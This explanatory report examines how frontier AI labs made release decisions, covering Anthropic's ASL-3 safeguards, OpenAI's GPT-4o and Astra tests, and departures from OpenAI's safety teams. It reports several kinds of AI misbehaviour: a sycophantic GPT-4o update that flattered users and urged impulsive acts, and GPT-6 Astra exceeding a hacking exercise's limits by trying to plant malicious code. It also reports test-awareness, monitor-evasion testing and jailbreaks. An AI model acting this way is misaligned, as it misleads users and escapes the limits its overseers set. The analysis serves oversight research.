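The most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers. These are language models that monitor users' messages and Claude's answers and block harmful exchanges. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, permitted and borderline uses. At first they covered only biological weapons. When Anthropic reran its biology prompts with the ASL-3 safeguards on, the safeguards blocked all the harmful answers.

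The classifiers were mainly a defense against universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic also paid outside researchers to find such methods, analyzed past conversations for signs of misuse and planned to fix new weaknesses within days or weeks. Organizations with legitimate reasons to work on sensitive biology could apply for exemptions from some of the blocking.

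The company introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Employees who wanted access needed a second person's approval, and new limits on outgoing data were meant to make it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. In its policy, the company had expected 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security, and at launch 5.2 percent did.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives an insider's account of this work. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the company's own policy. In his account, researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Engineers then had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked,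 ruled on exemptions and made sure that partner companies offering Claude used the same protections.

These people had different managers and priorities, and they didn't all agree about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without something like the policy, some teams would have prioritized the work and others wouldn't, leaving the model poorly protected. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to coordinate them. Even after the launch, staff who wanted to change a safeguard would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update of the public safeguards report.

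Karnofsky has a stake in the idea that such policies work, but he doubts whether this goal deserved all the effort it received. If his account is accurate, the threshold affected the company partly by giving its departments a common goal. The organizational lens explains this better than the technical one, because test results alone would not have coordinated so many teams.

### The amendment of May 14, 2025

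Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic therefore no longer had to show that it was highly protected against theft by these insiders.

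In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. It reasoned that a weapons disaster of the kind ASL-3 addresses would probably involve many people using an unprotected model, and that they would more likely get one through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, so excluding them would not change the risk much. For models that can automate AI research, the main worry was that the model itself would sabotage the company from within, which does not require theft.

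This argument is coherent but has weaknesses. The amendment doesn't say how many employees can request access. The standard still requires protection against criminal groups, which could steal weights by taking over the account of an employee who has access. The rule requiring a second person's approval reduces this danger, but the standard no longer requires protection against the employee who holds the account. Thieves might also steal the weights for reasons unrelated to weapons and then pass them on.

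Karnofsky describes confusion within Anthropic about what ASL-3 security meant. Some people thought it required that even technically skilled employees with authorized access be unable to steal the weights, while others assumed a lower standard. He thinks the higher standard was unrealistic in the time available and that Anthropic probably met the lower one even without the limits on outgoing data. The amendment settled the disagreement in favor of the lower standard.

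### The activation and the amendment through the three lenses

The technical lens explains the activation well. Anthropic released two models on the same day and gave stronger safeguards to the one with the more worrying test results. The launch schedule can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both. But the company had decided to protect its next most advanced model before it had the final results, which weakens this evidence.

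The organizational lens also predicts the activation, because the policy had a written rule for inconclusive tests and staff had spent months preparing the safeguards. The two lenses would have made different predictions if the safeguards had not been ready on time. Kaplan's comments to Perrigo fit the personal lens. He favored caution when the risk was unclear, and he was one of the two people who decided. But he made these comments as the company was preparing or announcing the release, and a different officer following the same rule might well have made the same decision.

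The amendment is harder to explain through the technical lens. Anthropic based its reasons on an analysis of the threat, but it cited no new test or incident, and its reasons do not explain why the change came eight days before the launch. Staff may have first studied the threat closely while preparing the safeguards, which would explain the timing. The organizational lens explains the timing more easily, because it predicts that a lab will adapt its rules to what its teams can deliver by the launch date. The disagreement Karnofsky describes makes this explanation more plausible.

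The amendment does not prove that Anthropic would otherwise have broken its policy. The company's ASL-3 report assesses its security against the amended standard, so it doesn't show whether the same measures would have met the old one. The personal lens adds little here. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose any change to the policy, and the board had to approve it, but nothing on record shows who wanted this amendment or whether anyone objected.

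### The grey zone

Nine months after the activation, Anthropic still didn't know whether the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the grey zone, where a company can no longer make a good case that a risk is low but has no compelling evidence that it is high.

Epoch AI explained that a model that does badly on biology tests probably adds little risk, but a good result is ambiguous. The tests mostly measure knowledge and planning. A person who wants to build a weapon also needs practical laboratory skills, equipment and materials, and experts disagree about how much these requirements limit an amateur. When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite of its policy, it wrote that its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high.

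The next step is to watch people do laboratory work with and without a model's help. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. A finding that an older model was dangerous would probably apply to its stronger successors, but the company would have to start again after a reassuring one. Epoch AI also warned that laboratory trials could overstate the risk by giving participants equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, or understate it by ending too soon.

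When a test result is inconclusive, the decision depends mostly on whether the lab's policy requires proof of danger or proof of safety. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, an inconclusive result led to more safeguards, but it would have changed nothing under a policy that required proof of danger. Once such a rule exists, staff who follow it and staff who reason about each model from scratch may make the same decision.

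### The rulings on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic had a separate threshold, called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 security and write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. According to the *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), that model didn't cross the threshold. In February 2026 the company reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, but said that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

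The tests had become too easy for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that, with one experimental setup, the model sped up a task 427-fold, past the 100-fold mark for that task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's reasoning. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the company relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff because the model had reached the top of most of the tests.

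A survey is a reasonable way to answer this question, since the threshold concerns jobs at Anthropic and the staff know what those involve. But the survey had only 16 respondents, and they worked for the company that wanted to release the model. They may also have had different ideas of what it means to replace a junior researcher. An outsider can't check their answers by running the test again, as they could with a benchmark score.

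The policy's rule on unclear evidence applied here too. Anthropic had added safeguards in biology because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Here it concluded that it could still rule this out, though with less confidence than before. The evidence for ruling it out may have been stronger in this case, but the published record does not allow a precise comparison.

Anthropic also made the ruling matter less. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write sabotage risk reports for future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and to make those reports meet the standard required above the threshold. In the first such report, Anthropic argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Opus 4.6 was also already under ASL-3, so Anthropic had done much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

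This may be sensible analysis, because a precaution that doesn't depend on a doubtful judgment is worth having. It may also be an organization's way of avoiding an awkward declaration. The facts fit both. The personal lens deserves more weight here than for Opus 4, because two executives had to interpret mostly subjective evidence, and other people might have interpreted it differently. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but thought the process behind it was breaking down.

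Karnofsky says he felt pressure to find that models were below the higher thresholds, where the consequences for Anthropic would have been much more serious, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments. Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have affected Anthropic comparatively little, so the company had less reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed it.

### Restricting who can use a model

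A lab can also respond to worrying results by limiting access. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it first released only a much smaller version. It published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no published capability threshold at the time. Its staff judged the risk directly, and the staged release gave them time to look for actual harm.

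Anthropic relied on much more testing when it restricted the Claude Mythos models in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model the company assessed under its rewritten policy, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the model's system card. The new process put less emphasis on whether a model had crossed a threshold and more on the overall level of risk.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* cites evidence from two areas about Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On cybersecurity tests of developing ways to exploit software flaws, Mythos 5 scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 but only modestly above Mythos Preview. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for helping to create novel weapons. But the company said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help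 well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic dealt with this by offering two versions. Claude Fable 5 had classifiers that detected requests related to cyberattacks and biology. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes Fable 5 as Anthropic's most capable model with general access. By November 2026, organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The two 5.2 versions shared an underlying model but differed in their safeguards and in who could use them.

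Anthropic had planned to limit, without telling users, Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Sabotage AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that the company made this restriction visible after an outcry. Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, as those about cybersecurity and biology already did. The change was a response to users' complaints rather than to a new test result.

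The technical lens explains the general form of the Mythos restrictions, because the limits applied in the areas where tests had found the greatest dangers. But Anthropic could also build on the classifiers for the public and the exemptions for approved organizations that it had developed for Opus 4. A lab without these might have had to choose between releasing the model to everyone and holding it back, even with identical test results.

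### What the test results changed

In Anthropic's cases, test results most clearly influenced the safeguards and who could use a model. They were part of the reason that Opus 4 got stronger protection than Sonnet 4, and that the public version of Mythos 5 blocked some requests about biology and cyberattacks. In both cases, Anthropic could respond to the results with a practical measure and still sell the model.

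Other factors could influence a release decision more when staff had to interpret test results without a clear threshold, as with Opus 4.6, or when Anthropic changed the standard itself, as it did on May 14, 2025. There is also little evidence that test results affected when Anthropic released its models. It prepared the ASL-3 safeguards early, partly so that customers would not have to wait. The clearest delay was for the full GPT-2, which OpenAI held back for nine months although no threshold required it.

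## How schedules and launch routines shape releases

Test results seem to have done little to change when Anthropic released its models. According to the organizational lens, release dates come from product planning. Managers choose a date to suit a conference, a sales target or the usual interval since the last model, and engineers, marketers and partner companies then arrange their work around it. The more people do so, the more expensive a delay becomes. Testers can't examine the final version of a model until training ends. If a lab plans to finish training six weeks before the launch, but training overruns by five and the launch date stays the same, the testers have one week.

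The work is also divided among teams. One tests whether the model helps with biological weapons, another whether hackers could steal it, and a third whether users like it. Each team can approve its own part without anyone having examined the whole, and a problem that no team is responsible for can pass every check.

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing the first option that meets a minimum standard. Simon thought people do this because they lack the time and information to find the best option. A lab that satisfices releases a model once it passes the required checks, without looking for the best combination of date, tests and safeguards. This can be sensible if the checks are demanding, but someone with a deadline may be tempted to treat a doubtful result as a pass.

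Safety frameworks often leave room for schedules to shape releases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only the written frameworks, and companies' practice may be better or worse. But if nobody has clear authority to stop a launch, it will probably go ahead on the planned date.

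### Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process at NASA. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal called an O-ring had let hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan showed that engineers had known for years that gas was damaging the O-rings, even though the design was not supposed to allow it. When they first found damage, they studied it and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety. The shuttle flew again and returned safely, so the damage began to look normal. When later flights caused more damage, the engineers widened their definition of what was acceptable.

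Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people in an organization accept a departure from their own standard so often that the departure becomes the standard. She found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, including a formal review before each flight, although many people believed they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. They could not calculate the temperature at which the O-rings would fail, but NASA's managers expected numbers. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation.

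A single decision can be evidence of satisficing, but normalization of deviance develops over a series of decisions. Showing that it happened at an AI lab requires evidence of a standard the lab set for itself, a departure from that standard, and later decisions in which staff treated the departure as normal.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and speech, in May 2024. The release was the first major test of the company's new safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week. Three anonymous sources told the newspaper that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry because the company's leaders had already set a launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

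An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the team that ran the tests said a week was enough to complete them, although the timing had been "squeezed". He had expected the tight schedule, and in April he and the company's leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests, booked evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leaders, that there would be little time. The group at least had a role in this launch, whereas other releases reportedly bypassed OpenAI's board or review body.

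Under the fallback plan, a bad result would have changed which version OpenAI launched, but probably not the date. The plan is defensible on technical grounds, because staff expected the model to pass and the company had a tested substitute, so it had less to gain from waiting. But a low estimate of the risk doesn't explain why the team had so little time, which the representative said was "not the best way to do it". The organizational lens explains the short testing time better, because the date was fixed and the testing had to fit. The personal lens may also apply, since the company's leaders chose the date, but no one has reported that a particular leader insisted on keeping it over the team's objections.

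The week covered only the tests for catastrophic risks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, had access to versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June. They started about two months before the launch and finished more than a month after it. Some of the later work may have concerned multimedia features that OpenAI had held back. But the tests for catastrophic risks mattered most to the launch decision, because OpenAI's framework allowed it to deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower on them with safeguards in place. OpenAI published the system card on August 8, about three months after the launch.

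The spokesperson said OpenAI would allow more time in future, and the representative recalled the team's reaction as "Let's not do it again." The people involved still saw the short testing period as an exception, at least in 2024, so this was not yet normalization of deviance.

### The update that flattered users

The following spring, OpenAI's launch procedure failed with no reported shortage of time. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The sycophantic new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see a problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

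OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. Staff ran automated tests of its abilities and behavior, experienced employees tried it by hand, and a small number of users received it in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the old version. Safety tests could also block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some of OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the procedure, and none of the required tests measured sycophancy.

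The update combined several changes to the model's training, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, some employees who tried the model said it "felt" slightly off. The automated tests and the A/B test had gone well, so the company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the employees' impressions alone. It launched the update because users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

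The technical lens explains the decision fairly well. OpenAI gave more weight to the figures than to the testers' impressions and judged the risk to be low. The organizational lens explains why the evidence was so incomplete. No team had to measure sycophancy before a launch, and testing the changes separately could not reveal their combined effect. OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline or a leader who insisted on the launch, but a company explaining its own mistake has reasons to leave out both.

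As at NASA, experienced people had a worry they couldn't quantify, and the decision followed the figures. Normalization may also have played a part. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company had updated the model several times since launch. If those updates caused no serious trouble, a known weakness could have come to seem acceptable. But OpenAI does not report that testers had raised the risk before earlier updates and been overruled.

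The company responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

It is unclear whether Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro late or only published the results late. Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, announced the model on March 25, 2025, as the company's most intelligent and labeled it "experimental", but there was no model card. On April 9, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that the lack of a model card appeared to violate Google's promises at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. A spokesperson had told them a week earlier that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that the documents were "forthcoming".

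Google published a six-page card on April 16, 22 days after the launch. The company denied breaking its commitments (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested two explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have a new policy of withholding the results until a model was available to all its users.

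Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives some support to the second explanation. In it, the company said that it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, and that the next would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. By then Google was calling the model a "preview". Labels like this allowed it to give the public access to a model before the full report was due under its own schedule. The organizational lens explains this well, because the report's timing depended on the product's release stage rather than on test results. OpenAI also relied on a category that spring, when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model".

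The other explanations have less support. Google did not say that the card was late because the risk was low, and there is no sign that a particular executive held it back. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under growing pressure to be first. That may be true, but such pressure could have delayed the card through either strategic calculation or the launch schedule.

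A longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks by outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. It did not say when they had tested Gemini 2.5, so Bankston's first explanation is still possible.

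This case comes closer to normalization of deviance than the two at OpenAI. Google had promised to report on its models' risks, released a major model without a report, and then had a written schedule under which publishing the report after release was normal. But Google may have had this schedule before the release, in which case it was following its own rule.

### Grok 4 and the missing system card

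xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. A day earlier, its chatbot had made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), Musk and the team did not mention this during their hour-long demonstration. They promised a coding model in August and another new product in September.

On July 17, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Grok 4 had no system card. xAI did not answer when asked whether one existed or would be published. Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless".

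In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published by August 20, xAI judged the overall risk of misuse and loss of control to be low, given its safeguards. Without them, the model scored between 60 and 71 percent on a virology test, about three times the human experts' average. xAI had added filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. The card covers the versions available in August, so it doesn't establish that xAI had these results or filters at launch. Even if xAI did have them, a finding of low risk would not explain why the company didn't publish it for weeks.

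The personal lens supports two opposite predictions here, even though Musk ran the company and led the launch. He had warned since 2014 that AI threatened humanity, which suggests that he would want thorough safety reports. He had also publicly promised a rapid series of products, which suggests that he would not wait for them. Choosing the second prediction after the release is hindsight. A simple forecast of no change would have been right, since xAI had not disclosed safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either.

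That pattern soon changed. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports tests run before the model's release on September 19. Musk was still in charge, so his attitude alone cannot explain both the missing card and the later ones. Public criticism may have had an effect, as may the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, which began to apply in August 2025. The Grok 4 card specifically mentions customers in the EU. xAI was still publishing cards a year later, including the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated August 12. Five days later, the company corrected several results in that card, including those on self-harm and honesty.

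### GPT-6 Astra and the releases of autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with a system card on the same day.

| Model | First release | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | August 8, 2024 | About three months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | By August 20, 2025 | Six weeks at most |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | None |

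OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released it in stages, starting with a limited set of organizations.

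Many outsiders tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but at least two had little time. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days. It found few cases of misbehavior, but the model often recognized that it was being tested, so Apollo concluded that its results were not substantial evidence either way. UK AISI also had limited time and could not complete its tests of whether Astra can evade monitoring while carrying out a multi-step task as an agent.

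UK AISI had run into a similar problem with GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness, but the institute could not verify the final version.

Even so, short tests can be informative. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which the internet appeared to be accessible by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, the model went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions excluded the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. One of OpenAI's own tests missed this problem. It offered the model a forbidden shortcut during difficult hacking tasks, and the model never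 took it.

Astra's test results clearly influenced its safeguards. Before the launch, OpenAI paused internal work that used the model without meeting its new security requirements. It also extended its monitoring for unauthorized actions to outside users. The technical lens explains these measures well, but not why Apollo had only three days with such a capable model. A fixed launch date would explain that, but OpenAI has not published when it set the date or how much time the testers asked for. Reporting a short testing period as a routine limitation could be a sign of normalization or of greater openness than in 2024.

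Astra was one of several major releases that autumn. Its record does not cover how much time outsiders had with GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or the four Gemini 4 models that Google released within seven weeks, or when the safety documents for those models appeared.

### Does a faster rhythm mean shallower testing?

Four releases in seven weeks are about 16 days apart on average. If a lab had to finish testing one model before starting on the next, each would get about that long. But several teams can work in parallel, and testing can begin long before a release, so the time spent testing a model can differ from the interval between launches.

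The organizational lens still predicts that when releases come quickly, labs will reuse old tests, give outside testers days instead of weeks, change safeguards after the last outside test, and correct their documents after launch. Several of these shortcuts occurred with recent OpenAI models. For instance, OpenAI corrected the health results in Astra's system card 19 days after publication because staff had configured the tests wrongly. On the same day, it added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

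Other evidence, however, suggests that a fast schedule doesn't prevent a company from documenting its tests. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o about three months after release, but published Astra's at launch, and at least eight outside organizations also tested Astra. xAI began publishing model cards during the months for which Musk had promised a rapid series of products. A document published on time can still report shallow tests.

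Automation also lets labs do more in a given number of days. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours, which can be split across many machines. The four private firms that looked for jailbreaks by hand and with automated tools had worked on earlier OpenAI models, so they had experience to build on. Trials in which people do laboratory work are much harder to speed up, so a fast release schedule should affect them most.

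Frequent releases can justify less testing of each model if it differs only slightly from its predecessor. Anthropic's 2025 rule for full testing followed this principle. But OpenAI had expected the April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle", and several small changes combined to cause the harm.

To find out whether the schedule determines how deeply models are tested, researchers would have to compare how long outside testers had with each one. It would support the organizational lens if testers get less time whenever releases come closer together, even for models with worrying results, and the technical lens if they get more time with the more dangerous models, whatever the schedule. This comparison requires labs to publish each tester's access dates, and the British lawmakers asked Google for such timelines in August 2025.

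## Why safety teams lose resources and people leave

Besides time before a launch, a safety team needs computing power for experiments, enough staff, early access to new models and a say in whether the company releases them. Other people in the company control all four, and each can shrink without anyone deciding to give up on safety.

Labs train and run models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that the research, product and safety teams all want. Suppose a manager divides them every quarter between a product that customers are waiting for and a research project that may take years. The manager can justify giving the chips to the product each time, but after four quarters the research has hardly begun. A safety team can shrink in much the same way if the lab lends its researchers to a launch and doesn't return them, or doesn't replace those who leave. A launch date fixed in advance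 can also leave the team less time with a new model, as it did with GPT-4o, and less influence over the release.

The organizational lens would explain a safety team's decline this way. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented case for testing that explanation.

### The promise of 20 percent

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an automated researcher roughly as capable as a human one and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work, so the plan depended on GPUs from the start.

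OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This was less than a fifth of the company's computing power, because the amount was fixed in July 2023 and the company kept buying more. As an invented example, if OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year and promised 20 units in total, the effort would get 5 units a year. If the company's capacity then doubled every year, that share would fall from 5 percent in the first year to about 0.6 percent in the fourth. OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem, not specifically to the team, and expected "many teams to contribute".

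*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received anything close to this amount. Half a dozen people familiar with its work said the team got its GPUs through the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the team's more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of computing power.

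One source told Kahn that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, nobody could have shown before July 2026 that the company was behind on its commitment.

The organizational lens explains this well. OpenAI made a four-year promise but budgeted by the quarter, and without an agreed measure, no manager had to notice how far the total had fallen behind. Still, identifiable executives decided to refuse the team's requests. It would help to know how often they refused other teams' flex requests. If they refused nearly everyone, OpenAI was short of chips, whereas if they mostly refused the Superalignment team, they were giving its work a low priority.

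### Sutskever and Leike resign

Sutskever announced on May 14, 2024, that he was leaving, and Leike did the same the next day, according to ABC 17 News. In posts on X on May 17, quoted by CNN (2024), Leike said that he disagreed with the leadership's "core priorities" and had "reached a breaking point". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

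OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. As Kahn describes their reply, they wanted to emphasize testing models under development much more than theoretical ways of making future models safe. They don't mention the 20 percent in the passages he quotes, and OpenAI did not answer his questions about it.

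Their reply supports a technical explanation. Research on hypothetical systems may be a poor use of scarce chips if tests of current models find problems the company can fix now. Some prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, also thought fears of AI destroying humanity were exaggerated. But Altman and Brockman gave their reasons after the team's leaders had resigned. If those reasons had guided the budget all along, OpenAI would probably have revised its public promise when its judgment changed.

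The personal lens has more support. Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to secure its share of GPUs. Five of them said access became worse after November, as the lens predicts for a team that loses its senior backer. One source disagreed and said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

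Both accounts can be partly true. The organizational lens explains why the team might have had too few resources from the start, and the personal lens explains why it later had even fewer. But if the dissenting source is right that little changed in November, the personal lens loses most of its support in this case.

### How many people left, and why

The only turnover figure for OpenAI's safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024. He said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what a person can do, and that only about 16 remained by late August.

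That is a loss of 47 percent. If the departures began in January, they took about eight months, and a full year at that pace would have removed about 61 percent of the group. OpenAI has not published a company-wide departure rate for comparison. The group was small, and the count depends on who was working on AGI safety and whether people who moved to other teams still belonged to the group. Kokotajlo said that some members of the Superalignment team had continued similar work elsewhere in the company. Still, few companies could lose staff that fast for long, so ordinary turnover probably doesn't account for all of the loss.

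By May, OpenAI had lost at least six safety researchers from different teams besides Sutskever and Leike, so a single conflict over GPUs doesn't explain the departures. Kokotajlo said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and had considered leaving even before the crisis over Altman's removal. He also believed that OpenAI was close to building AGI and wasn't ready for it. His loss of trust fits the personal lens, and his belief about AGI fits the technical one. He described the other departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up", but admitted that he couldn't speak for all of them.

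William Saunders, who spent three years on the company's alignment teams, including Superalignment, says he resigned partly because he distrusted the leadership. He also objected that the chief executive could overrule the Safety Advisory Group on whether a model was safe enough to release. This objection fits the organizational lens better than the personal one, because a different chief executive would not have removed it. His account of why he resigned doesn't mention the shortage of GPUs.

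People also leave jobs because of pay, exhaustion or a new venture. Sutskever went on to found the company Safe Superintelligence, and Leike joined Anthropic. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) notes that other OpenAI staff have also moved to Anthropic. Someone with an attractive offer may leave over a disappointment they would otherwise have tolerated. None of the former staff quoted here mentioned pay or exhaustion, but few people would do so in a public farewell.

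### Exit, voice and loyalty

When an organization gets worse, its members and customers can leave, or they can stay and try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Loyalty, an attachment to the organization, makes people put off leaving, which gives voice more time to work. Managers also listen more to someone who could leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organization loses its most determined critics.

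Saunders describes a case in which speaking up worked. The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not rule out releasing a model at the "Critical" risk level. A senior executive asked him whether he couldn't imagine wanting to deploy such a model. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release models at the "High" or "Critical" level unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted it. On other questions, he felt that people in power ignored the ideas he proposed to them.

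He later wrote that many, perhaps all, of the people who had spoken up in that discussion had left the company. This is the loss Hirschman warned about. The commitment remained, but other people would have to defend it the next time an executive questioned it.

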